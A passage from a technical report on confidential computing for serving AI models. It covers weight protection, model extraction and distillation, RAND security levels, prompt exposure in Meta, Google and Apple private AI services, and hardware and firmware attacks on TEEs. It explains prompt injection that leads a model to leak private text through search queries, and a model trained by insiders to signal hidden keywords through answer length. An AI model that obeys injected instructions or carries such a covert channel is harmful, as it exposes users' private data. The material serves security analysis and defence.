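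Revocation has a similar limit. When the developer revokes a server's access, the key service refuses the server's next key request. A server already running the model doesn't need to make another request, because its CVM has the data key and its GPUs hold 140 GB of plaintext weights that can be used without a key. It can continue serving the model until someone stops it. If an attacker has copied the plaintext elsewhere, the key service cannot revoke access to that copy.

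The developer can limit the damage by writing the inference program to request new permission every hour and shut down if it receives no reply. This works as long as the program is running and has a reliable clock. A hostile hypervisor cannot forge the permission, but it controls when the CVM runs, so it could pause the CVM just before the deadline. The weights would then stay in the GPUs' memory while the program that should erase them was frozen.

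### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for release policies. Help Net Security reports that it is a developer preview with a specification, a Python library and a public test suite. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the serving programs and hardware evidence that the model's developer accepts. The developer and a custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it.

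The exchange resembles the key release described above, with evidence from the GPU where the policy requires it. The key service also stores the identity of the manifest it should follow, so a caller cannot substitute a more lenient one. This should make the policy edit harder, because an attacker would need both signatures on a new manifest and a way to make the key service accept it. The two signatures would not stop a custodian who could read the keys from the service's memory.

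The manifest also requires the serving program to renew its authorisation regularly, and to stop serving and erase its key if the authorisation lapses. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a production server has erased its memory.

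OPAQUE's public evidence mostly covers the protocol's logic. The reference software passes all 91 checks in the test suite, which cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the program runs, and the tracking of models derived from the original. Siddique also ran a small demonstration in which the key service released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused it to one whose measurement had changed.

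The checks and the demonstration both use synthetic attestation evidence. The demonstration runs the key service and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, without real weights or a TEE. The test suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPU reports, although the weights are on the GPUs most of the time. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not independent certification.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It says two independent builds of the library produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs matter more because they could reveal errors in handling real certificates, but an outside group would have to repeat them before a developer could rely on them for a valuable model. Matching builds show only that the published source code produces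 the published library.

Because the format relies on attestation, it also cannot detect a stolen signing key, as OPAQUE acknowledges. Siddique notes that if the developer approves a program with a function that exports the weights, the program can still export them after it passes attestation.

### Losses through a fault in the inference server

The inference program has to read the weights to work, so an attacker who takes control of it can read them too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an attacker could do this. A bug in the code that parses prompts could let a customer run commands inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). A hostile host can attack by sending malformed replies to the CVM software that looks up network names, handles encrypted connections or requests keys. Either attacker could also exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel or PyTorch.

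NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a product that runs each application in its own small CVM. The paper promises model owners that the host will never see their model in plaintext, but this promise, like NVIDIA's threat model, doesn't cover flaws in the application. An intruder who exploits a serious flaw can copy the weights into shared memory, where the host can read them.

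RAND's fourth level calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, which is attractive because the weights are so large. A service that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 140 GB of weights would take about 40 days to leak. RAND reports that its experts debated such limits heatedly. Some considered them very effective and easy to combine with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal use.

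Envelope encryption leaves a gap in this defence, because an attacker who has already copied the encrypted file needs only the 32-byte data key, which would fit in a single short answer. The inference program should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has loaded the weights. The limit also has to be in hardware that the attacker does not control. A limit on the cloud company's own network switch, for example, does not protect the developer against that company.

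### Rebuilding a model from its answers

A customer can learn about the weights without breaking into anything, because every answer depends on them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted an exact part of the weights this way. At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers, h, by a matrix W:

z = W × h

The result, z, contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h has only d numbers, where d is a few thousand. Every possible z therefore lies in a space of only d dimensions. The attacker collects more than d lists of scores and uses linear algebra to count how many are independent, which gives d, the model's internal width. The attacker can also recover the matrix W from the same data, up to an unknown d × d transformation.

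The researchers extracted this matrix from two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that extracting it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on options that revealed or adjusted token scores, which OpenAI and Google restricted after the researchers told them about the attack. If the developer's model had a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 8,192, the matrix would contain about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the model. The method does not extend to the other layers.

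Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its exact weights. A customer sends many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy may be worse than the original, but making it requires no special access. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft proposal in IETF format, would restrict the release of model information more sensitive than ordinary answers. It acknowledges that a customer allowed to collect ordinary answers can still train on them.

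Confidential computing does not address either technique, because in both cases the approved program gives the customer the answers it is supposed to give. RAND recommends limiting the number of requests per account at its third level, and "output reconstruction" and detecting adversarial outputs at its fourth, but says the effectiveness of many such defences is uncertain. User privacy can also make detection harder. If the developer cannot see the law firm's prompts, it cannot search them for signs of extraction, so the monitoring has to run inside the CVM.

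### RAND's security levels 4 and 5

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. A system at security level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the most capable countries carry out more than a hundred times a year. A system at security level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

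RAND includes confidential computing at SL4 "when available". In mid-2024 it considered the technology immature and not ready for production, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. Products have since reached the market, but they satisfy few of RAND's conditions. The first three conditions below apply to the TEE itself, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The rest come from RAND's lists for the system around it.

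| Level | Condition | Present products |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 | The TEE has protections against physical attacks | Not met. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, and Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel signing key with an interposer |
| SL4 | A key generated and stored inside the TEE encrypts the weights | Not met by a cloud key service, or by NVIDIA's flow if the developer creates the keys elsewhere. A developer can build it |
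| SL4 | The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code | Partly met. Measurements fix the code, but NVIDIA's GPU firmware and some cloud firmware are closed |
| SL4 | Hardware limits the output rate | Outside the TEE. The developer has to add it |
| SL4 | The organisation has four independent layers of security | Confidential computing can supply only some of them |
| SL5 | No alternative way exists to access or retrieve the keys | Not met where an administrator can edit the policy or restore a backup |
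| SL5 | The system resists advanced side-channel attacks, and inference takes constant time | Not met. NVIDIA excludes side channels |
| SL5 | Hardware comes from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source | A matter of judgement about AMD, Intel and NVIDIA |
| SL5 | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except in production | Outside the TEE |
| SL5 | The organisation has eight independent layers of security | Not met by confidential computing alone |

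At SL4, the most serious unmet condition is the one about physical attacks, because the developer cannot fix it with better software. Guards, locked rooms and searches for foreign devices can partly compensate when the developer controls the building, but they help much less when the building belongs to the operator whom the TEE is supposed to exclude.

In the running example, the weights are secure only if the processor and all eight GPUs are, so the nine chips don't count as nine layers of defense. If each chip had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be about 8.6%. With four real layers, an attacker would have to defeat all of them. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures really were independent, the chance that all four failed would be 0.01%.

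The conditions for SL5 are also hard to meet while serving a model to the public. RAND wants the weights on a network with no outside connection, but makes an exception for production because customers have to be able to reach the model. To protect the weights in production, it recommends developing devices similar to the small security chips that hold cryptographic keys, with an interface specialised for machine learning. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies.

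Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that includes requirements for facilities, staff, suppliers and communications. Its appendix still lists open questions about machine security and cryptographic protection. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are between SL2 and SL3, and that a few of the most advanced are starting on SL4. This is a personal estimate because, as the speaker notes, the companies do not publish this information.

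## When are prompts and answers exposed?

A prompt is exposed wherever someone outside the TEE can read it or a copy of it. The developer loads its weights once, by a fixed procedure, but a customer such as a law firm sends new text all day, and each request may pass through other systems and leave copies there. An outsider can also learn something about the text from the size and timing of encrypted traffic.

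### One contract, two services

Suppose a lawyer asks the model to summarise a contract. The table shows who can read the text when encryption ends where the request enters the provider's network, as in most AI services, and when it ends inside the TEE.

| Stage | Encryption ends at the front door | Encryption ends inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's computer | The lawyer, the app and anyone who has broken into the computer | The same |
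| Internet | Nobody, though observers see sizes and timing | The same |
| Front-end servers | The provider, its cloud company and intruders in either's systems | Nobody |
| Inference | The provider and the cloud company, unless the model runs in a TEE | The approved program |
| Web search | The provider and the search company can read the query | The same |
| Logs and crash reports | Staff with access to them | The same staff, but only for what the approved program exports |
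| After the answer | Anyone who can open the stored history, caches or review copies | Depends on what the approved program keeps or sends out |

A provider can run its model in a TEE and still decrypt prompts when they enter its network, before they reach the TEE. The law firm should therefore ask where its encrypted connection ends as well as where the model runs.

### Routing a request without reading it

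If encryption ends inside the TEE, the provider's front-end servers have to check accounts, enforce usage limits and route requests without seeing the text.

Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries for WhatsApp, does this with two layers of encryption. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company has since updated, describes the route:

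1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential from Meta. It proves that the phone belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one.
2. The phone starts an attested TLS connection meant for a CVM. It wraps the messages for this connection, together with the credential, in an outer layer that only Meta's gateway can decrypt.
3. It sends the package to a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's internet address and forwards the package to Meta.
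4. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer, checks the credential and chooses a CVM. It still cannot read the inner layer.
5. The phone checks the CVM's attestation report and its entry in a public log. If both pass, it sends the user's messages, which only the CVM can decrypt.

This method, called Oblivious HTTP, splits information about each request between a relay and a gateway. Fastly's relay receives the phone's address but cannot read the request, and Meta's gateway receives the request without the address. If the two companies cooperated, they could match requests to users but still could not read the messages. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that only a contract prevents this cooperation. The diversion attack on attested TLS is more serious because it could expose the messages.

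### What the approved program sends out

An approved program may be designed to send text out of the TEE. Web search is the clearest example. When a response requires current information, Meta's model writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. According to Meta, the CVM sends this query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company.

Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to search queries, and it limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. Up to 500 characters can therefore leave the TEE for every prompt, which is too few for a contract but enough to name two companies and ask whether a regulator would allow their merger. Users can see the exact queries afterwards and switch search off.

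Prompt injection could also expose private data through search. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a group chat message. The instructions could tell the model to copy private text into a search query. The white paper's threat model says that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders because the features share no data with anyone else, but its chapter on search cites prompt injection as a reason to limit the number of queries. The chapter on search is more accurate for users who leave search on.

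A retrieval database creates a similar problem. The law firm might let the model search its old case files, using software that turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the database runs outside the TEE, its operator sees the embedding and the passages that match it. An attacker can often reconstruct much of a short passage from its embedding, so sending the embedding instead of the text doesn't reliably keep the question private. To protect both the question and the matching passages, the database has to run in a separate attested TEE or inside the same CVM as the model.

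Logs are harder to control because engineers need them to keep a service running. Meta allows a log entry to leave the CVM only if it matches a pattern on an approved list. The list is part of the measured image, but each application's engineers write it, and an overly broad pattern could let message text through. Meta also keeps an unfiltered copy of these logs inside the CVM. If a program wrote message text to that copy, the text would outlast the request, and someone who broke into the CVM later could read it.

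An ordinary crash report can contain a copy of the failed program's memory, including users' text. Meta disables remote login to its production CVMs and gives engineers a small diagnostic program with a fixed set of commands. Meta's crash reports list the functions that were running and omit any entry the program cannot match to known code, because it might contain user data.

Data can also leak from the user's device. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's app could log the body of a response from the TEE if it contained an error code or the app could not interpret it. Meta's engineers could search these client logs in plaintext, and Meta planned to keep some of the data for 30 days and the rest for 90. Error messages seldom contain a whole answer, and the auditors rated the problem low severity. Meta did not fix it during the audit and said it relied on code review and on collecting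 little data.

### What remains after the answer

An ordinary chat service stores conversations on its servers so that users can return to them. Meta instead keeps the history on the phone, which sends it again with every request. This removes the stored copy from the server, but the first message of a ten-turn conversation enters a CVM ten times, possibly a different one each time.

Providers also store the results of earlier calculations. As a model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer, and it consults them when it generates the answer. This attention cache can be large. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number, the size is:

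2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A contract of 10,000 tokens would produce a key-value cache of about 3.3 GB. Some providers keep the cache after the answer, in the server's memory or on disk, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. The cache is as sensitive as the contract, because someone who had both the cache and the weights could recover the text by trying each possible first token, seeing which one produces the stored numbers, and repeating this for each token that follows.

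A prompt cache shared between customers can also leak information about prompts through response times. If a customer sends the opening of a standard contract and the answer starts unusually quickly, another customer has probably sent the same opening recently. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this.

Meta deletes each request's attention cache when the request ends, so the model must process the earlier conversation again for each new request. Suppose the lawyer sends the 10,000-token contract and each later question and answer adds 1,000 tokens. By the tenth request, the model has processed 145,000 tokens in total, compared with about 19,000 if the cache had been stored.

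Many services keep copies made for abuse review longer than any others. A provider may keep prompts for a set period so its staff can investigate a suspicious account, and may keep flagged conversations longer. A TEE does not protect these copies once the program has exported them. Before sending a contract, the law firm needs to know whether any part of the service makes such copies, who can open them and when the provider deletes them.

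Deletion also has no effect on encrypted traffic that someone has already recorded. Hess and colleagues noted that Private Processing did not use encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which leaves recorded prompts open to the same "harvest now, decrypt later" attack as encrypted weights. Meta had not resolved this by the end of the review, but said it was working on the change and that the system's anonymity made such an attack unlikely.

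### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Chat services usually stream an answer to the user a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each piece, so packet size still reflects the length of the text inside. For example, if a service sends one token per packet and encryption adds 50 bytes to each, the answer "The contract is void" produces packets of 53, 59, 53 and 55 bytes, counting the spaces. An observer cannot read the answer from these four sizes, but the sizes and timing of hundreds of packets may indicate an answer's topic.

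In *Whisper Leak*, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or (2025), of Microsoft, tested whether classifiers could recognise a sensitive topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent these, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, to 28 language models. They then recorded the encrypted replies and trained the classifiers on them.

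For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of target conversations found). A real observer faces a harder task because few conversations are about the target topic. If there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

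McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the classifier would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation. For many models, they could make it strict enough to flag only target conversations, and it still found 5–20% of them. An internet provider or a government could use such a classifier to identify some of the people asking about a subject, though it would miss most of them. The experiment covered only one topic, and an observer would have to train a new classifier for each subject.

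The researchers tested three countermeasures: adding random padding to packets, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have since added filler of random length to their streamed answers.

A TEE doesn't prevent this attack, because the observer only needs to watch the network. A relay hides the user's address from the provider, but it doesn't protect against someone watching the user's connection to the relay.

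Hess and colleagues describe a version of the attack that an insider could build into the model. Engineers at Meta could train the model to add many invisible characters to its answer whenever a prompt contains certain keywords. The user would notice nothing, but the engineers could see from outside the TEE that the encrypted answer was much longer than usual. The auditors recommended padding answers so that many different lengths look the same. For example, if a service rounded every length up to a power of two, answers of 700 and 1,000 bytes would both become 1,024 bytes. Meta agreed that the impact was low and had not fixed the problem when the review ended.

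### Why an attacker wants to choose the server

If an insider compromises one CVM, the damage depends on whose requests reach it. Suppose a service has 1,000 CVMs and assigns each session to one at random. A particular user has a 0.1% chance of reaching the compromised CVM in any one session and about a 9.5% chance of reaching it at least once in 100 sessions. If the insider can recognise that user's requests and direct them to the compromised CVM, the chance rises to 100%. Meta uses the term "non-targetability" for protection against this kind of targeting.

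In the version that Hess and colleagues examined, Meta supplied the keys that the phone used for its anonymous credential and for the outer encryption layer. Meta could have given one user a different key from everyone else and then recognized that user's requests by the key, even after the relay had removed the address. Meta could also have issued one user a faulty credential and watched for the request that failed.

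Meta fixed these problems before launch. Phones now get the keys from Fastly, which should serve the same keys to everyone, and they require a mathematical proof that each credential is valid. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that a second auditor, NCC Group, independently found the de-anonymisation risk.

An insider could still try to link an anonymous request to a phone by comparing when the request arrived with when the phone fetched a credential, and could narrow the search to one region. To test a guess, the insider could send the target some messages and wait for a request to summarise them. Meta expects this to become harder as more people use the service, and plans to separate fetching credentials from first using them.

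Some features also no longer send all their traffic through the relay. The latest white paper says that once the system has chosen a CVM anonymously, later traffic may go directly through Meta's servers, which may then see the user's address. Meta relies on random selection of later connections, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of CVMs to choose from. Hess and colleagues reviewed a design in which requests went through the relay, so their findings do not cover this change.

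### Meta, Google and Apple

Google's Private AI Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone, such as summarizing recordings on a Pixel. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), phones connect to attested Google servers that use SEV-SNP. The AI models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

Private Cloud Compute does similar work for Apple's phones and computers but doesn't use SEV-SNP, TDX or NVIDIA's confidential mode. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers built with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system, in which the whole server is the protected environment. The phone encrypts each request for a group of servers whose software it has checked. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, roles that Meta divides among several companies.

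| Measure | Meta | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against retention | No server-side history, and no attention cache after the request | Designed to discard inputs and results after the session | Deletes data after the answer, and storage keys do not survive a restart |
| Against operator access | CVMs without remote login, and filtered logs | Encrypted memory, and no remote login on the TPU platform | No remote login, and only predefined logs |
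| Against targeting one user | Outside relay and anonymous credentials, with direct traffic for some features | Outside relays and anonymous tokens | Outside relay and single-use credentials |
| Outside review | Audits by Trail of Bits and NCC Group | Audit by NCC Group | Published software images and a research environment |

Meta's service has the most detailed public audit. Hess and five colleagues at Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and running servers. They found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing on the server or that it kept the data afterwards. They also found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Three of the eight show how prompts could have escaped from a CVM that passed attestation:

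- **Settings loaded after measurement:** the host gave the CVM a file of settings that the measurement did not cover. An insider could have used it to make Linux load a malicious library, which could then log every message. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their values.
- **Unmeasured hardware tables:** the hypervisor also supplied tables describing the virtual machine's hardware. These tables can contain small programs, and a malicious one could have read protected memory. Meta's new start-up software checks them against a measured value.
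- **Unverified GPUs:** the CVM switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked an attestation report from the GPU. A fake device could have posed as the GPU and recorded the data. The CVM now verifies the report before the service starts.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) counts 16 problems as resolved, four as partly resolved and eight as open. The open problems are all of low or informational severity, but two of the partly resolved ones are of high severity. Outsiders still cannot rebuild Meta's CVM images from public source code, and the phone's check did not tie an attestation report to a processor that Meta owned. Attestation keys from some compromised AMD chips are freely available online, so an insider could have used one to impersonate a CVM. Meta now publishes a list of its authorised processors in an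 outside log, but the auditors say this does not fully establish where those processors came from or whether anyone has tampered with them.

NCC Group's separate audit of Meta found 21 problems. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that Meta fixed 16, had one still pending and accepted the other four as risks. One of the fixed problems was an unnecessary network interface through which data could have secretly left the CVM. The two audits list 49 findings in total, but some describe the same flaw.

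NCC Group found a timing side channel in Google's relay that could unmask users under certain conditions. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google considered the risk low because the system's many users create a lot of noise. This defence is similar to Meta's and is weakest when few people are using the service. NCC Group (2025) also reports that it could examine several components only to a limited extent, including the relay, crash dumps and the controls on outgoing calls, though it considers its overall coverage reasonable. These components deserve a closer review because prompts are most likely to leave the protected system through them.

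Apple relies more on inspection by outside researchers. When Apple announced the service, Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that the custom, proprietary technology would make external audits much more complex. Apple later released some source code and a research environment that runs the server software on a Mac. Researchers can use the environment to look for faults in the software, but not to confirm that every server in Apple's data centres is physically sound.

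### Hiding prompts while looking for misuse

A provider that cannot read its customers' prompts cannot review them for misuse, such as writing malware or planning a fraud. Meta runs safety models inside the TEE to address this. One checks answers before they leave the TEE, and the service can withhold an answer without showing anyone the conversation. Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the CVMs that classify text, because it might reveal the classification.

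Automatic checks inside the TEE cannot replace all of an abuse team's work. Investigators look for patterns across many requests, such as a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts. They also read flagged conversations to find out what their classifiers missed. If requests are anonymous and are deleted once answered, the provider cannot do either. It also can't identify which accounts to ban, and it may learn of a new kind of misuse only when a victim reports it. Anonymous credentials can slow misuse by limiting how many requests each user makes, but they don't help the provider detect it.

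The case for hiding prompts is that stored text puts all users at risk, including the great majority who do nothing wrong. An employee can misuse it, a thief can steal it and a court can order the provider to hand it over. Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality, so a promise that only a few trained reviewers will read their contracts may not be enough. WhatsApp users already expect that Meta cannot read their messages, and an AI feature that sent those messages to a review team would break that expectation.

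A compromise is to let the safety model send out a limited alarm, perhaps a single bit indicating that an account has broken a rule several times. The provider could then suspend the account without reading its prompts. But the same channel could be used to report anything the provider or a government wanted to find, since a classifier trained to recognise weapons could be replaced by one trained to recognise political dissent. To rule this out, outsiders would need a way to check what the classifier is trained to recognise. Meta publishes digests of its models and system prompts in the outside log while keeping their contents private, so the public can see that a model has changed but not what it now detects.

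How much the provider needs to see depends on what the model can do. Checks inside the TEE are probably enough for a model that summarises family messages, since it would be little help to a criminal. But a model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious harm through a series of requests that each look harmless, so hiding all of them from the provider is much riskier. A provider could offer full privacy for weaker models and require customers of the strongest ones to identify themselves or accept automated monitoring across requests. Under such an arrangement, the law firm could still keep its contracts from human readers, but it would have to let a program inside the TEE keep some information about its earlier requests.

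## Can the operator break in through software?

The operator can break in through software on some versions of the hardware and firmware. Even if a service keeps every prompt inside the TEE, the prompts are exposed if the host can read or infer the contents of the CVM's memory, which researchers have repeatedly done with software alone. AMD or Intel had a fix for most of the serious flaws by the time they became public. An attack on AMD's third-generation EPYC chips is harder to fix because it undermines the version check that distinguishes patched servers from unpatched ones.

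### What the operator still controls

SEV-SNP and TDX cut the hypervisor off from a CVM's private memory, but the hypervisor still controls when the CVM runs and on which processor core. It also allocates memory and delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop its work to handle an event. The operator chooses the UEFI firmware, which sets up the motherboard before any operating system starts. The CVM also shares caches and internal connections with everything else on the processor.

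Some older attacks used these ordinary powers against the CVM without breaking its memory encryption. In Heckler and WeSee (2024), the hypervisor sent unexpected interrupts to the CVM's operating system, whose response changed data to the attacker's advantage. CacheWarp used a processor instruction that discards recent writes from the cache, returning parts of the CVM's memory to an earlier state.

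### Fabricked and the missing table entries

The AMD Secure Processor has to fill in the Reverse Map Table (RMP) before the table can protect a CVM's pages. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how a malicious operator could make this step fail while the server appeared to start normally.

An EPYC processor consists of several small chips joined by a network that AMD calls Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the fabric send each request either to memory or to a device, such as a network card. The Secure Processor sets the rules for memory and locks them. The UEFI firmware sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows how the board is laid out. AMD treats this firmware as untrusted and does not check its signature, so an operator can replace it. Two faults combined to make the attack possible:

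- The Secure Processor did not check that the firmware had locked the device rules before it switched on SEV-SNP.
- When the Secure Processor wrote to memory, the fabric applied the device rules before the memory rules.

A false device rule could therefore send the Secure Processor's writes to an address where nothing received them, instead of to the RMP. The table kept whatever contents the hypervisor had put there. Those contents included the entries that protect the RMP, so the hypervisor could also keep editing the table after start-up.

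The researchers used this access in two ways. The first was to switch on debug mode, which lets the host read and write a CVM's memory. The setting is stored in an encrypted control page that only the RMP protects from overwriting. The hypervisor cannot read the page, but each random change to the right block of ciphertext has a 50% chance of switching debug mode on. This should take two attempts on average, and in 1,006 trials the average was 1.97 attempts, or about 1.6 milliseconds. The change comes after attestation, so the customer has already received a correct report, and the CVM cannot detect the failed attempts.

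The other use was to forge a report. The control page also contains the CVM's measurement, which the researchers replaced with that of an approved program. Every time they did this, the Secure Processor signed a report that described the wrong program.

For the developer, a forged report is as bad as direct access to the CVM's memory, because the operator could get its own program through attestation, obtain the data key and decrypt all 140 GB of the weights. With debug mode, the operator could instead read the law firm's contract in the approved CVM, along with the session keys that protect traffic to the GPUs.

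Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for the two older generations, and they did not try it on rented cloud servers because a mistake could have disabled the machine. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would hinder an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor but not a malicious cloud company that designs its own boards.

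A firmware update can add the missing check. The Secure Processor needs to confirm that the device rules are locked, or lock them itself, and then check again that they don't overlap with protected memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the flaw as CVE-2025-54510, rate it medium severity and state that Google has already applied a mitigation. The researchers could not tell whether the order in which the fabric applies its rules is a hardware fault, or whether correcting it would require a new generation of chips.

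In May 2026, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) described a related attack. The hypervisor could change the addresses assigned to devices inside the processor, such as the unit that manages power. This again affected how the Secure Processor's memory traffic was routed, and it let an attacker make the Secure Processor write values the attacker chose. AMD accepted the flaw as within SEV-SNP's threat model and published an advisory.

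### Attacks on AMD's version numbers

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD's processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed, but Google found a fault (CVE-2024-56161) in the signature check. Someone with administrator access to the host could load altered microcode and compromise a CVM running there. This put weights, prompts and keys at risk while the CVM was using them.

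Google had updated its own servers by the time it disclosed the flaw in February 2025. Google Cloud also told customers the minimum versions to look for in an attestation report: 4 for the Secure Processor's bootloader, 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the microcode. Customers who enforced these minimums did not have to rely on Google's claim that it had installed the update.

That check is useful only if an old version cannot pass itself off as a new one. Under the original SEV, each chip had one fixed signing key. An attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key and then sign reports for any version. SEV-SNP's signing key, the VCEK, is meant to prevent this. The chip derives it by hashing a secret root seed a number of times that depends on the version, v, which runs from 0 to 255:

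seed for version v = root seed, hashed (255 − v) times

Version 10 receives the root seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's seed by hashing its own once more, but version 10 cannot compute version 11's because the hash cannot be reversed. The chip repeats this derivation for the bootloader, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, so the final key depends on the versions of all three.

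The scheme fails if someone obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did so on a third-generation EPYC processor, again with software alone. Their attack, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw in how the chip decrypts the Secure Processor's firmware to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD had mentioned the flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. Others had run their own code there by disturbing a chip's voltage or clock, which requires physical access.

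Shen and Qin's code ran only as an outdated firmware version, which should not have had access to the root seed. The seed is stored in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that hold permanent settings. AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked writing to them. Shen and Qin used this gap to recover the seed in an attack called BadFuse.

Anyone with the seed can compute the signing key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released yet. The signing key lets an attacker forge a report but does not directly give access to a CVM's memory. The attacker could then use the forged report to obtain the data key for the weights, even on a computer without a TEE. A firmware update could not repair a chip whose seed had leaked, because the attacker could compute the new version's key as well.

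Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on the third generation, the first with SEV-SNP, and published their code. A developer that still accepts these chips should therefore treat their version numbers as unproven. Refusing that generation is safest, but it would shut out honest operators who still use it.

### Google's reviews of TDX

Intel has given Google's researchers access to the source code of the TDX module. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud reviewed version 1.0 before its release and found 10 confirmed vulnerabilities. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, mainly for virtual machines inside CVMs and for live migration, which moves a running CVM to another server during maintenance.

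*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities in the new version. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, has a severity score of 7.9 out of 10 and could give the host full access to a CVM. When a CVM moves, the module at the destination imports the CVM's settings and checks that debug mode is off. The import can pause to let the host handle interrupts. During the pause, the module still accepted a request to set up a new CVM in the same place. That request could switch debug mode on and leave it on even if the rest of the setup failed. The import then resumed without checking the setting again.

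The host could then read the CVM's memory and the key that encrypts the migration data. An operator could start a migration within a single server, leave it unfinished and keep reading the CVM's memory while it continued to serve customers. This would expose prompts as they arrived, as well as any weights and keys in memory.

The flaw affects only CVMs that allow migration. The attestation report shows this setting, so a key service can refuse them. Intel's fix makes the module reject a new setup once an import has begun. The other four flaws, with scores of 4.1 to 4.4, leak parts of the module's own memory, up to 8 KB in one case. These leaks could help an attacker prepare a more serious attack, but they do not directly reveal a contract or the weights.

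Google's team did not examine side channels that reveal a CVM's memory accesses. They also could not review MCHECK, the Intel code that verifies how the firmware has configured the server, because its source was not available. The Fabricked attack defeated AMD's counterpart to that check. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to run similar experiments on Intel's processors but gave up because Intel has not documented the mechanism. The lack of a published Fabricked-style attack on TDX is therefore weak evidence that Intel's check is sound.

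### Following a prompt through the tokenizer

A hostile host can recover a prompt without reading the CVM's memory by watching where the tokenizer looks up pieces of text, because those locations depend on the prompt. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts this way from outside a TDX CVM.

TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block pages because it needs to do so when rearranging memory. Blocking pages also reveals which page the tokenizer uses, and cache timing narrows the location to a 64-byte line. In llama.cpp, a popular inference program, each token's entry stays in the same place until the program restarts, so the order of the lookups reveals the text.

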